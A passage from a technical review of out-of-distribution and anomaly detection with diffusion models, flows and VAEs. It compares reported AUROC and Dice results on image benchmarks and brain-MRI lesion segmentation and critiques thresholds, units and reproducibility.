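Raonić and colleagues give a derivation, which they call heuristic, of why the joint likelihood should track the error. It bounds the error by ε^α / p(x, y), where ε is the average error in training and α is between 0 and 1. It starts from a bound of ε^α, which holds for nearly all inputs from the training distribution, whatever their density. Dividing by p, which is assumed to be at most 1, only loosens this bound. This gives no reason for errors to grow where the density is low, so the case for the method rests on the experiments.

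When Raonić and colleagues attached a CIFAR-10 classifier's predicted label to each image as an extra channel, SVHN images still got higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. They then filled the channel with labels drawn at random from the classifier's probabilities, which makes it noisy when the classifier is unsure. The two likelihood distributions now overlapped, and they separated better only after the group limited the CIFAR-10 images to those that the classifier labelled correctly and with high confidence. Similarly, in the tumour experiment, predictions that missed the tumour completely often got the highest likelihoods, because an empty mask is the simplest output. Adding noise to the background during training reduced this problem.

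## Finding abnormalities in medical images with diffusion models

A hospital could use an OOD detector to flag a whole image as unfamiliar, such as a head scan sent to software built for chest X-rays, or to mark where in a scan a tumour or stroke lesion lies, which is harder. Diffusion models flag whole images almost perfectly when the images show different organs, but less well when healthy and diseased images come from the same source. Results for locating lesions depend heavily on the kind of lesion. Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers found in *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025) that the best methods match an expert's outline fairly well for bright tumours but hardly at all for small lesions.

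### Recognising an unfamiliar scan

Graham and colleagues tested DDPM-OOD, which compares an image with its reconstructions from many noise levels, on the MedNIST collection. MedNIST has 10,000 images in each of six classes: X-rays of hands and chests, CT (computed tomography) scans of the abdomen, chest and head, and magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the breast. They trained a separate model on each class and treated the other five as OOD. The table gives AUROCs at the original image size of 64 × 64 pixels.

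| In-distribution class | Glow likelihood | DoSE | Autoencoder, MSE | DDPM-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen CT | 0.929 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Breast MRI | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| Chest CT | 0.971 | 0.992 | 0.956 | 0.993 |
| Chest X-ray | 0.549 | 0.765 | 0.969 | 1.000 |
| Hand X-ray | 0.736 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.999 |
| Head CT | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.900 | 0.997 |
| Average | 0.855 | 0.940 | 0.951 | 0.998 |

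On images enlarged to 128 × 128, DDPM-OOD scored at least 0.995 on every class. These are its most consistent results, but the test is easy because images such as hand X-rays and head CTs differ in shape, contrast and texture. Even a plain autoencoder averages 0.951. DDPM-OOD improves on the other methods mainly for the two X-ray classes, where Glow's likelihood does badly. The test doesn't show whether DDPM-OOD would detect a diseased chest among healthy ones.

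In July 2025, Abdi and five co-authors tried a detector that, like DiffPath, follows an image along its path to noise without reconstructing it. It adds up the noise predictions from five steps and takes the norm of the sum, does the same for the rate at which the predictions change, and adds the two norms. As in DiffPath-1D, a kernel density estimate then flags unusual values of this total.

They used five datasets from MedMNIST (a different collection with a similar name) and one dataset of Covid-19 chest X-rays. In their near-OOD test, both groups of images come from the same dataset. If the dataset has two classes, the healthy images are in-distribution and the diseased ones OOD. Otherwise, they held out some classes, such as the rarer ones, as OOD. In the far-OOD test, the other datasets are OOD. The table gives both AUROCs, near-OOD first. The reconstruction baseline uses a diffusion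 model conditioned on healthy images and compares images by pixel error and LPIPS together.

| In-distribution dataset | Glow likelihood | Diffusion reconstruction | Diffusion path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.339 / 0.454 | 0.842 / 0.860 | 0.896 / 0.956 |
| Skin lesions | 0.539 / 0.237 | 0.748 / 0.660 | 0.773 / 0.991 |
| Colon tissue | 0.640 / 0.331 | 0.834 / 0.914 | 0.921 / 0.966 |
| Kidney cells | 0.650 / 0.500 | 0.624 / 0.800 | 0.646 / 0.999 |
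| Chest X-rays, pneumonia | 0.557 / 0.512 | 0.826 / 0.728 | 0.868 / 1.000 |
| Chest X-rays, Covid-19 | 0.654 / 0.090 | 0.672 / 0.682 | 0.893 / 0.707 |
| Average | 0.563 / 0.354 | 0.758 / 0.774 | 0.833 / 0.937 |

Glow scores 0.090 on the Covid-19 dataset, which is as inverted as its result on SVHN. The path detector avoids this inversion, but its near-OOD results range from 0.646 to 0.921, well below what a clinic would need to screen patients.

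The strongest competing method is a density model trained with synthetic outliers, for which published results are available on four of the paper's datasets. The path detector performs about equally well on those four. The density model averages 0.798 on near-OOD tests and 0.979 on far-OOD tests, while the path detector averages 0.809 and 0.978.

The path figures come from two networks, one for colon tissue and one for kidney cells, each trained once and reused. Heng and colleagues had left open whether a network trained on everyday photographs would work for medical images, and in these tests it did not. On the near-OOD test for blood cells, an ImageNet network scored 0.597, compared with 0.886 for a network trained on blood cells and 0.896 for the colon-tissue network. A network trained on all the colour datasets together scored 0.775. On pneumonia, the ImageNet network scored 0.456, which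 is below chance. A network trained from scratch on blood cells needed about 10,000 images to come close to the colon-tissue network.

According to the paper, the colon-tissue network handles colour datasets and the kidney-cell network handles grey ones. But the 0.868 for pneumonia, a grey dataset, matches the colon-tissue network's score in a separate table. If the group chose the better network for each dataset, the averages are somewhat optimistic. The paper also doesn't specify whether the colon-tissue network's training images included the classes held out in its own near-OOD test.

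The detector takes 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for the reconstruction baseline, but it doesn't show where an abnormality is. It returns one number for the whole image, so a radiologist would still have to search for the reason.

### Subtracting a healthy version of the scan

Methods that locate lesions mostly reconstruct. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. train a diffusion model on brain scans of healthy people, usually one two-dimensional slice at a time;
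2. add noise to a patient's slice up to an intermediate level;
3. denoise it, which should give a healthy-looking version of the same brain, because the model has learned only healthy anatomy;
4. take the squared difference between the two images at each pixel, which gives an anomaly map;
5. mark every pixel whose difference exceeds a threshold.

Diffusion models can be trained to find abnormalities without outlined lesions. The usual alternative, supervised segmentation, trains a network on scans in which experts have outlined lesions by hand. Mahé, Bannier and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging*, note that such networks perform best on curated benchmarks but can perform worse on diseases missing from their training data.

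The usual measure of success is the Dice score. If X is the set of pixels that the method marks and Y the set that the expert marked, then

Dice = 2 |X ∩ Y| / (|X| + |Y|),

which is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that don't overlap. Researchers prefer it to AUROC here because lesions cover a tiny part of the brain. A detector can rank pixels well overall and still mark far more healthy pixels than diseased ones.

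The same number of wrongly marked pixels lowers the Dice score much more for a small lesion than for a large one. Suppose a method marks all of a lesion and also 100 healthy pixels. If the lesion has 1,000 pixels, Dice is 2,000 / 2,100, or 0.95. If it has 50 pixels, Dice is 100 / 200, or 0.5. Scores for different diseases therefore aren't comparable unless the lesions are of similar size.

Dice also depends on the threshold. Many studies use the expert's outlines for the test images to choose the threshold that gives the highest Dice on those same images. Mahé and colleagues call the resulting scores optimistic upper bounds.

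### Too little noise or too much

The main difficulty is choosing the noise level in step 2. With too little noise, the lesion remains in the "healthy" version and doesn't show up in the difference. With too much, the model also replaces healthy anatomy, so the difference is large all over the brain.

Obscuring a tumour can take a lot of noise. As a rough calculation, suppose a tumour of 32 × 32 pixels is 0.3 brighter than the tissue around it, in an image whose pixel values run from −1 to 1. With the original DDPM schedule, the noise at t = 250 has a standard deviation of about 0.95 relative to the image. Averaged over the tumour's 1,024 pixels, the standard deviation falls to 0.03, so the tumour stands out by ten standard deviations and the denoiser can easily recover it. Reducing that margin to one standard deviation takes noise ten times as strong, which the schedule reaches at about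 t = 670.

A fold of the brain's surface that is 4 pixels wide and has a contrast of 0.5, averaged over a 4 × 4 patch, stands out by about two standard deviations at t = 250 but only 0.2 at t = 670. The noise therefore hides the patient's folds well before it hides the tumour. When there is enough noise to hide the tumour, the model has to fill in folds based on its training data. These won't match the patient's own, and every mismatch looks like an abnormality.

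### AnoDDPM and structured noise

In 2022, *AnoDDPM* by Wyatt, Leach and colleagues changed the noise to try to hide large tumours. Gaussian noise has equal power at every spatial frequency, but images have most of their power in the low frequencies, which correspond to large, smooth shapes. Gaussian noise therefore corrupts these shapes less than fine detail, and the group wanted noise that corrupts them strongly too.

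AnoDDPM uses simplex noise, a technique from computer graphics that artists use to generate landscapes. An algorithm places random slopes at the corners of a triangular grid and interpolates between them, which gives smooth blotches. AnoDDPM adds six layers of this noise. The coarsest has blotches on the scale of 64 pixels, and each further layer is finer and 0.8 times as strong as the one before. A network that learns to remove these blotches from scans of healthy brains should also remove a tumour, because a tumour looks rather like a blotch.

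*Patch2Loc* (2025) points out that the derivation of the DDPM relies on Gaussian noise at each step, and that simplex noise has no known distribution of that kind. A model trained with simplex noise still learns to clean up images at many levels of corruption, but the link between the denoiser and the score, on which most detectors for whole images rely, no longer holds.

Wyatt and colleagues trained a diffusion model on MRI scans of 100 healthy people and tested it on 22 patients with brain tumours, using four slices per patient, all containing tumour. They denoised from noise level 250 of 1,000 and marked a pixel as abnormal if the squared difference between the scan and its reconstruction was above 0.5. The context encoder in the table is a network that fills in hidden regions, and f-AnoGAN is an older generative method. The AUROC is calculated per pixel.

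| Method | Dice | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 0.383 | 0.373 | 0.468 | 0.863 |
| AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 0.009 | 0.006 | 0.032 | 0.601 |
| Context encoder | 0.252 | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.707 |
| f-AnoGAN | 0.128 | 0.362 | 0.080 | 0.789 |

Even the best method marks less than half of the tumour pixels, and most of the pixels it marks are healthy. The Dice scores exaggerate the difference between the two kinds of noise, although the difference is real. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, a pixel has to change by 0.71 to pass the threshold, and reconstructions made with Gaussian noise stay too close to the input for that. A lower threshold would have raised their Dice score, but with an AUROC of 0.601 it would still have been poor.

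The noise levels that gave the highest Dice were very different for two patients with large tumours, so tumour size alone doesn't determine the right level. The group chose a level of 250 by a grid search on this dataset, and a hospital without outlined tumours couldn't repeat that search. The model did poorly on tumours next to the brain's folds, and it sometimes added a ventricle (one of the brain's fluid-filled cavities) to a slice that shouldn't contain one.

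Simplex noise doesn't always help. Graham and colleagues found that it worsened detection of whole unfamiliar images, and used Gaussian noise when they adapted AnoDDPM as a baseline. In *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024), simplex noise gave the best detection, with an AUROC of 0.708, but reconstructed healthy scans much less accurately than Gaussian noise and left visible artefacts. The method that restores healthy tissue most accurately evidently doesn't always find the most disease, because an accurate reconstruction also preserves the disease.

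### Changing only the suspicious part

Three later methods try to remove the lesion without disturbing the rest of the brain.

The oldest method, by Walter Pinaya and colleagues (2022), runs the diffusion model on a compressed version of the scan. An autoencoder turns the image into a small grid of features, and the diffusion model learns what these grids look like for healthy brains. *The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) describes the test-time procedure. The method adds noise at several levels and averages the differences between what the model predicts and what it should have predicted to produce a heatmap. It then refills only the region that the heatmap marks, leaving healthy tissue outside it unchanged, and a decoder turns the repaired grid back into an image.

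The same paper compared diffusion methods with a much simpler network, a denoising autoencoder that removes noise from an image in one pass. It also tried a third kind of noise, made by drawing random values on a coarse grid and enlarging the grid to the size of the image. *A Survey of Emerging Applications of Diffusion Probabilistic Models in MRI* (2023) reports that, on head MRI and CT, the coarse noise worked better than both Gaussian and simplex noise, and the autoencoder with the best noise detected lesions better than AnoDDPM or Pinaya's method. The diffusion models produced sharper and more convincing images of healthy brains.

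pDDPM, a method by Finn Behrendt and colleagues, adds noise to one patch of a slice at a time and leaves the rest visible. The model restores the patch using the surrounding anatomy, which shows where the patch lies and what should continue into it, so strong noise does less damage. If a lesion is larger than the patch, though, the visible part can still lead the model to reproduce the lesion inside the patch.

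AutoDDPM, which Cosmin Bercea and colleagues presented in 2023, finds the suspicious region automatically. It first adds a lot of noise to the scan, denoises it, and compares the result with the original to obtain a mask. It then stitches the reconstruction into the masked region and keeps the original everywhere else. Finally, it adds a little noise and denoises again, so that the patch blends in with its surroundings. Damage to healthy anatomy in the first reconstruction matters less, because most of it never reaches the final image.

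### One test for fourteen methods

*Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (Bercea, Wiestler and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen methods on two sets of MRI slices, FastMRI+ and ATLAS. FastMRI+ contains 171 abnormalities of 13 kinds, such as swelling, masses and enlarged ventricles. An expert drew a box around each one, and a method counts as detecting an abnormality if it marks at least 10% of the pixels in the box. This rule is lenient, so the paper also reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and falls when a method marks a lot of healthy tissue. ATLAS contains stroke lesions with exact outlines. The Dice scores on ATLAS use whichever threshold works best on the test images. The smallest quarter of the lesions each cover fewer than 71 pixels of a 128 × 128 slice.

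| Method | Detected, of 171 | F1 | Stroke Dice, all | Small strokes | Large strokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDDPM | 159 | 0.415 | 0.183 | 0.086 | 0.378 |
| PHANES | 157 | 0.391 | 0.218 | 0.055 | 0.544 |
| pDDPM | 153 | 0.276 | 0.170 | 0.037 | 0.437 |
| RA | 142 | 0.397 | 0.145 | 0.028 | 0.423 |
| AnoDDPM, simplex noise | 133 | 0.231 | 0.178 | 0.035 | 0.523 |
| AnoDDPM, Gaussian noise | 114 | 0.146 | 0.082 | 0.028 | 0.232 |
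| f-AnoGAN | 99 | 0.117 | 0.084 | 0.013 | 0.282 |
| Plain autoencoder | 25 | 0.022 | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.132 |

Neither PHANES nor RA uses diffusion. PHANES masks and refills suspicious regions as AutoDDPM does, but with older kinds of generative network, and RA combines an autoencoder with an adversarial network. RA detects more abnormalities than AnoDDPM with either Gaussian or simplex noise and has a much higher F1, and PHANES has the best Dice on strokes. Restricting the change to a suspicious region therefore seems to matter more than using a diffusion model. Simplex noise again beats Gaussian noise, by a factor of about two on strokes, which is a more believable estimate of its value than the original 0.383 against 0.009.

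AutoDDPM finds the most abnormalities but does worse on large strokes than AnoDDPM with simplex noise. Bercea and colleagues suspect the cause is how experts outline strokes. Experts often mark the entire region that a stroke has affected, including tissue that looks normal, so a method that changes only visibly damaged tissue overlaps less with the outline. This is plausible, but the overlap would also be lower if AutoDDPM left part of a large lesion unrepaired.

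The comparison favours the leading methods, because the group that ran it developed both AutoDDPM and PHANES, and because each Dice score uses a threshold that nobody would know in practice. Even so, no method exceeds a Dice score of 0.22 on strokes overall.

### What the radiologists judged

The same paper proposes three measures of how well a model restores a scan to health, which separate the two ways of failing. One uses LPIPS to check that healthy scans come back unchanged. Another, built on the FID, checks whether restored scans of patients resemble healthy scans as a group. The third is the harmonic mean of two quantities based on SSIM:

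- the similarity between input and output in healthy tissue, S_H;
- how much lower the similarity is inside the lesion, S_H − S_L.

If a model preserves both healthy tissue (S_H = 0.9) and the lesion (S_L = 0.85), the score is about 0.09. If it changes the lesion (S_L = 0.4), the score rises to 0.64. An autoencoder that copies everything scores zero. This measure requires outlined lesions, so researchers can use it to compare models but not to tune one without labels. Across all the methods, the three measures together correlated strongly with detection.

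The group then asked 16 radiologists, 13 residents and three board-certified, to rate 180 images each. Thirty were real scans without disease, and 30 came from each of five methods: AutoDDPM, pDDPM, AnoDDPM, RA and a masked autoencoder. The radiologists didn't know which were which. They scored each image from 1 to 5 for realism, image quality, and how healthy the brain appeared.

Real scans scored only slightly higher for realness than the generated ones. AutoDDPM's images often passed as real, and the masked autoencoder's were consistently the least convincing. The more experienced radiologists told real from generated images more clearly than the residents. In ratings of health, RA's images came close to real scans, while AutoDDPM and pDDPM still left signs of disease, especially where the original lesion was large. The radiologists' ratings of realness and quality agreed very well with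 LPIPS, and their ratings of health agreed somewhat less well with FID.

The diffusion models produced more realistic brain images, but not healthier-looking ones. Radiologists judged these restored images, but the study didn't test whether the anomaly maps helped anyone find a lesion, find it faster, or avoid a mistake.

### A benchmark with thresholds fixed in advance

Frotscher and colleagues trained eight methods on about 3,000 scans of healthy people aged 6 to 89, from six scanners. Before testing, they chose each method's threshold using 92 separate scans that contained the same kinds of lesions as the test data. This required labelled lesions but didn't use the test images.

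The scans were either T1-weighted images, which show anatomy clearly, or T2-weighted images, which show fluid and many lesions as bright. The table gives Dice scores for the two leading reconstruction methods and two other methods that compare features from a network trained on ImageNet.

| Lesions | Scan type | ANDi | Disyre | FAE | PatchCore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours | T2 | 0.425 | 0.645 | 0.467 | 0.372 |
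| Tumours | T1 | 0.232 | 0.264 | 0.437 | 0.321 |
| Strokes, scanners seen in training | T1 | 0.281 | 0.432 | 0.183 | 0.148 |
| Strokes, new scanners | T1 | 0.209 | 0.384 | 0.166 | 0.149 |
| Multiple sclerosis | T2 | 0.104 | 0.172 | 0.031 | 0.015 |
| Multiple sclerosis | T1 | 0.125 | 0.139 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| White-matter spots | T1 | 0.052 | 0.109 | 0.016 | 0.049 |

ANDi is the only true diffusion model of the eight. It trains on Gaussian noise added at several spatial scales, which serves the same purpose as simplex noise. It never builds a healthy image. Instead, at each of several noise levels, it compares the slightly less noisy image that the model predicts with the one computed from the scan, pixel by pixel. These are the same errors that make up the ELBO, kept separate for each pixel. ANDi combines the levels with a geometric mean, which is high only where the error is high at every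 level. For example, errors of 1 and 0.01 have an arithmetic mean of 0.505 but a geometric mean of 0.1.

Disyre, the best method in six of the seven rows, uses the diffusion model's step-by-step restoration but replaces the noise with artificial lesions. During training, it pastes patches of random shape, texture and brightness into healthy scans, and the network learns to remove them. It therefore learns from something like examples of the abnormalities, without needing labels. Removing the particular distortions and brightness changes it uses to prepare the training images lowered its performance.

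Every method performs poorly on multiple sclerosis lesions and white-matter spots. These lesions are small, and the same error lowers Dice more on a small lesion, but a score of 0.1 still means that nearly everything a method marks is wrong or that it misses nearly everything it should mark.

Frotscher and colleagues compared stroke patients, matched for the amount of damaged tissue, from familiar and unfamiliar scanners. When the lesions were large, most reconstruction methods did significantly worse on the unfamiliar scanners, while the feature-based methods other than FAE barely changed. A separate test confirmed that the scanner affected the performance of ANDi and Disyre.

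On scans of healthy people, every method produced more false alarms for older people, presumably because normal ageing changes the brain in ways that resemble disease. Every method also marked more tissue as abnormal in men than in women. These biases were smaller in the better methods but didn't disappear. A threshold that suits a 30-year-old woman would therefore flag too much tissue in a 70-year-old man.

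Finally, the group retrained the methods on 92 scans, 3% of the original number. Most reached almost the same Dice score on the validation scans, so training on more healthy brains evidently doesn't help a model distinguish abnormalities from normal variation.

### Pixel differences and missing comparisons

Frotscher and colleagues trace much of the weakness to the last steps of the procedure. The squared difference treats each pixel separately from its surroundings, and nobody has designed a distance specifically for brain scans. The same problem made the choice of distance decisive on house numbers. LPIPS solved it there, but LPIPS comes from a network trained on photographs. *BrainNorm* (2026) goes further and argues that differences between individual voxels (three-dimensional pixels) mix the signs of disease with imaging noise, and that a model should instead compare learned representations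 that stay stable when the scanner changes.

Mahé and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of generative models for brain scans up to December 2025, 11 of which used diffusion. Reported Dice scores were mostly between 0.30 and 0.75, higher than in the two benchmarks above, and the ranges for diffusion models, autoencoders and adversarial networks overlapped heavily. The reviewers did not say which type of model is best because the studies differed too much in data, thresholds and scoring.

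Neither Bercea's nor Frotscher's comparison includes the simplest detector, which marks every pixel brighter than a threshold. It could compete with diffusion models on T2 scans, where many lesions are bright. Disyre's score for tumours falls from 0.645 on T2 to 0.264 on T1, so brightness probably accounts for a good part of its success on T2. A similar baseline, average brightness, beat the diffusion model in the cloud test on satellite images.

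Both comparisons also omit a supervised segmentation network. Such a network would be the natural choice for common tumours with plenty of outlined scans, so the case for diffusion models rests on rare diseases and on lesions that no training set covers. Testing that case would require running both kinds of model on diseases absent from the supervised network's training data. FastMRI+ comes closest, with 13 kinds of abnormality, but several are too rare for reliable figures. For example, an absent septum (the membrane between two of the brain's ventricles) occurs in only one patient.

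## How the detectors compare with each other and with corrected flows and autoregressive models

Between 2018 and 2021, several groups got around the SVHN failure without diffusion models by correcting the likelihoods of flows, autoregressive models and VAEs, often with a single subtraction. In the main table of Heng and colleagues, the best of these corrected baselines and the best diffusion detector both average an AUROC of 0.928 over nine pairs of datasets. Other groups re-ran many of these methods and often got very different results, in one case 0.060 where the inventors had reported 1.000.

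### Comparing the likelihood with a second one

The SVHN failure comes largely from image complexity, so one family of corrections estimates how much of an image's likelihood reflects complexity alone and removes that part. In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues did this with a background model. They trained a second copy of the density model on images in which random values had replaced some of the pixels, and used

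detection score = log p_background(x) − log p(x).

The damage destroys the shapes in an image but preserves its general look. Anything that both models encode easily should therefore cancel, leaving the contribution of the objects.

The likelihood ratio's performance depends on how many pixels are replaced in the background model's training images. If none are replaced, the two models are the same and the ratio contains no information. If all are replaced, the background model learns uniform noise and gives every image the same probability, so the ratio ranks images exactly as the raw likelihood does. The useful amount lies somewhere in between, and finding it requires OOD images.

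The kind of damage also affects detection. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) trained VAEs on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CelebA faces at different brightness levels. With random pixels as the damage, the AUROC rose from 0.010 for the darkest faces to 0.870 for the brightest. With blurring, it fell from 0.941 to 0.004 over the same range.

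In 2021, Mingtian Zhang and colleagues proposed a ratio that needs no damaged images. Their second model is autoregressive and predicts each pixel only from a small neighbourhood, and the detection score is log p_local(x) − log p_full(x). The local model captures smoothness and fine texture, which account for most of the likelihood, so the ratio mainly reflects structure that depends on more distant pixels.

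Serrà and colleagues replaced the second model with an ordinary image compressor:

detection score = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the size of the compressed file in bits. A compressor is itself a kind of density model, since short files correspond to probable images, so this is a likelihood ratio as well.

The entropy identity shows when the subtraction works. Suppose the compressor wastes an average of w_p bits on each in-distribution image and w_q bits on each OOD image, compared with the ideal code for each dataset. With a perfect density model, the average corrected score is then higher for OOD images by

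KL(q‖p) − (w_q − w_p).

The entropies cancel, so if the compressor wasted no bits, only the divergence would remain, and the correction would work whichever dataset was in-distribution. Real compressors probably waste more bits on detailed photographs than on plain house numbers, which helps detection when the photographs are in-distribution and hurts it when the house numbers are.

### Subtracting file size from a diffusion likelihood

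The file-size correction needs only a likelihood, so it should also apply to diffusion models. Three groups tried it, and each got a different result. The table gives AUROCs before and after the correction.

| Pair | Likelihood | Liu and colleagues | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | raw | 0.180 | 0.091 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | corrected | 0.870 | 0.921 | 0.540 |
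| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | raw | 0.974 | 0.990 | 0.635 |
| SVHN against CIFAR-10 | corrected | 0.973 | 0.080 | 0.625 |

The correction worked as intended for Liu's group. For Heng's group, it improved detection when SVHN was the OOD set, where the corrected score reached 0.921 and 0.972, but made it much worse when SVHN was the training set, where the score was between 0.028 and 0.174. The corrected score averaged 0.451 over twelve pairs, lower than the 0.689 of the uncorrected likelihood. A score that mostly measured file size would behave this way, because it would flag small files whatever the training data.

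A wasteful compressor would give the file size too much influence, as would combining an NLL in nats with a file size in bits, which gives the size 1.44 times its proper weight. In the experiment by Javid's group, though, the correction is too weak and changes none of the twelve AUROCs by more than 0.020. This fits the earlier suspicion that the group's likelihoods contain large errors, which would outweigh any difference in file size.

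VAEs have a similar problem. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), in *Likelihood Regret*, applied the correction, using PNG compression, to a VAE trained on CIFAR-10. It reached 0.912 against SVHN but only 0.032 against random noise, which the raw likelihood detects perfectly. They point out that a VAE's likelihoods cover a narrow range. Under their VAE, the negative log-likelihood of noise is only 1.86 bits per dimension higher than that of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 5.33 for Glow and 6.60 for PixelCNN. Noise files are much larger than photograph files because noise can't be compressed, and this difference outweighs the small gap in likelihood.

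A mistake in units may explain part of this result. Xiao and colleagues report 5.98 bits per dimension for uniform noise under their VAE, but such noise has an entropy of 8 bits per value, and no model can encode it in fewer bits on average. The figure would be possible in nats, since 8 bits equal 5.55 nats. If the code subtracted file sizes in bits from NLLs in nats, the correction was again too strong.

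### Looking in both directions

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed the two-sided typicality test for groups of images, and later papers apply it to single images. Graham and colleagues ran it on Glow and measured an AUROC of 0.886 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, compared with 0.061 for the raw likelihood.

The rough formula given earlier for two bell curves of equal width, a² + (1 − a)², predicts 0.885 from that 0.061. For CelebA against SVHN it predicts 0.889, and the measured value is 0.888. On these pairs, the test only measures how far the likelihood is from its average, and its accuracy depends on how strongly the likelihood was inverted.

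Density-of-states estimation (DoSE), by Warren Morningstar and colleagues, applies the same idea to several statistics at once. For Glow these are

T(x) = ( log p(x), log p(z), log |det ∂f/∂x| ),

the likelihood and its two parts. DoSE fits a simple density model to the vectors of in-distribution images and flags images whose vector is improbable. The first entry is the sum of the other two, so the vector holds only two independent numbers, but these can reveal more than their sum. SVHN images have a slightly lower density at the mapped point z and a much larger stretching term than CIFAR-10 images, and the sum hides how unusual that combination is. Graham's group got 0.964 with a one-class support vector machine as the density model. MSMA does the same with ten score norms, and DiffPath with six sums.

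### An ensemble score that depends on its units

The ensemble score of Choi, Jang and Alemi, called WAIC after a criterion from Bayesian statistics, rests on the idea that separately trained models agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones:

detection score = −E_k[ log p_k(x) ] + Var_k[ log p_k(x) ],

with the average and the variance taken over the members k of the ensemble. In their experiments it separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 perfectly.

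The score can only do this if the variance makes up for SVHN's advantage in likelihood. That advantage is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 2,290 nats per image, in the 2018 Glow measurements. The variance on SVHN images must exceed the variance on CIFAR-10 images by more than 2,290, so the log-likelihoods that ensemble members assign to an SVHN image must have a standard deviation of at least 48 nats. This is less than 1% of the NLL of a typical SVHN image, so small differences in how the members trained could decide whether the method works.

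The two terms of WAIC also have different units, since the average log-likelihood is in nats and its variance is in squared nats. A standard deviation of 48 nats is about 0.02 bits per dimension, and its square, 0.0005, is negligible beside the gap of 1.075. In these units, WAIC ranks images as the average likelihood does.

Graham's group trained an ensemble of five Glows, and on all 15 pairs the AUROC of WAIC was within 0.004 of that of the plain likelihood. Either the five models gave nearly the same likelihoods, or the differences between them were too small relative to the scale of the likelihoods to matter.

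### How much the model would have to change

Likelihood regret, the method of Xiao's group, is designed for VAEs. A VAE's encoder maps an image to a distribution over latent codes with parameters τ, and its decoder, with weights θ, turns codes back into images. At test time, the method keeps the decoder fixed, adjusts τ to fit this one image as well as possible, and measures the improvement in the ELBO:

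regret(x) = max_τ ELBO(x; θ, τ) − ELBO(x; θ, τ_encoder(x)).

Likelihood regret removes the effect of image complexity more cleanly than a likelihood ratio does. An image's ELBO equals log p(x) minus the divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the true one. The regret subtracts the ELBO under the trained encoder from the ELBO under the best possible encoder distribution for that image. Both use the same decoder, so log p(x) cancels exactly, and the regret measures only how much worse the trained encoder's distribution is than the best one. The encoder should do badly on images unlike those it was trained on.

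Xiao and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.875 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The decoder has to stay fixed, because adjusting it as well lets the VAE fit any single image, and the AUROC drops to 0.195. The method reached only 0.691 on LSUN scene photographs and 0.714 on faces.

Choi, Yoon and colleagues extended the idea to any density model with a score called ROSE. It estimates how far the weights would have to move if the test image joined the training set:

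ROSE(x) ≈ gᵀ F⁻¹ g, with g = ∇_θ log p(x),

where F is the average of g·gᵀ over training images. F has too many entries to invert, so they approximate it layer by layer, and they standardise each layer's score and keep the largest. Dividing by F means that a gradient counts only if it is large compared with the gradients of normal images. This takes one backward pass per image, and their implementation handled about 110 images per second, compared with 2.5 for likelihood regret.

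ROSE scored 0.907 on SVHN with a VAE and 0.940 with Glow. Its scores in the brightness test ranged from 0.774 to 0.976. On LSUN with the VAE, it scored 0.526, little better than chance.

### One pair, many results

The table lists AUROCs for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The first column gives the figure each method's inventors published, and the others give results from later runs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for a VAE and the second for Glow. The file-size figures from Heng's and Javid's groups are for diffusion models.

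| Detector | Inventors | Morningstar and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Choi, Yoon and colleagues | Graham and colleagues | Heng and colleagues | Javid and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background ratio | 0.930 | 0.064 | 0.265 | 0.050 / 0.479 | – | – | – |
| File-size correction | 0.950 | – | 0.912 | 0.910 / 0.882 | – | 0.921 | 0.540 |
| Typicality test | – | 0.870 | – | – | 0.886 | – | 0.714 |
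| WAIC | 1.000 | 0.143 | – | – | 0.060 | – | 0.760 |
| DoSE | 0.955 | – | – | – | 0.964 | – | 0.752 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.875 | – | – | 0.953 / – | – | – | – |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.979 | – | – | – | – | 0.390 | 0.944 |
| LMD | 0.992 | – | – | – | – | 0.992 | 0.821 |
| MSMA | 0.991 | – | – | – | – | 0.957 | – |
| DiffPath | 0.910 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.729 |
| DiffPathV2 | 0.949 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.812 |
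| SCOPED | 0.814 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.658 |
| EigenScore | 0.778 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.810 |

Heng's group copied the Morningstar figures for WAIC, the typicality test and the background ratio, and presumably also the one for DoSE.

Chance explains little of this, because an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.015 even with the 500 test images per dataset that Javid's group used.

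The density model used in a correction explains more. Ren's group used an autoregressive model, but none of the later runs of the background ratio did. Xiao and colleagues argue that the ratio depends on how sharply the two models differ on single pixels, and that a VAE smooths over such differences. For Glow, 0.064 is about what the raw likelihood gives, so the background model probably removed very little. A reversed sign can't be the cause, even though 1 − 0.064 is close to the original 0.930, because reversing it would also turn Morningstar's result for SVHN against CIFAR-10 from 0.819 into 0.181.

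Heng and colleagues may have run DDPM-OOD without LPIPS, which is part of the method. Their figure of 0.390 is close to the 0.402 that Graham's group got with pixel error alone. On the six dataset pairs that the two papers share, Heng's results differ by 0.05 on average from Graham's pixel-error results and by 0.20 from those of the complete method. Heng and colleagues describe DDPM-OOD as a perceptual method, so they knew about LPIPS, but their numbers look as if it had little or no influence. The 0.944 from Javid's group is therefore a better guide to how well the method reproduces.

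### Faces that some groups detect and others don't

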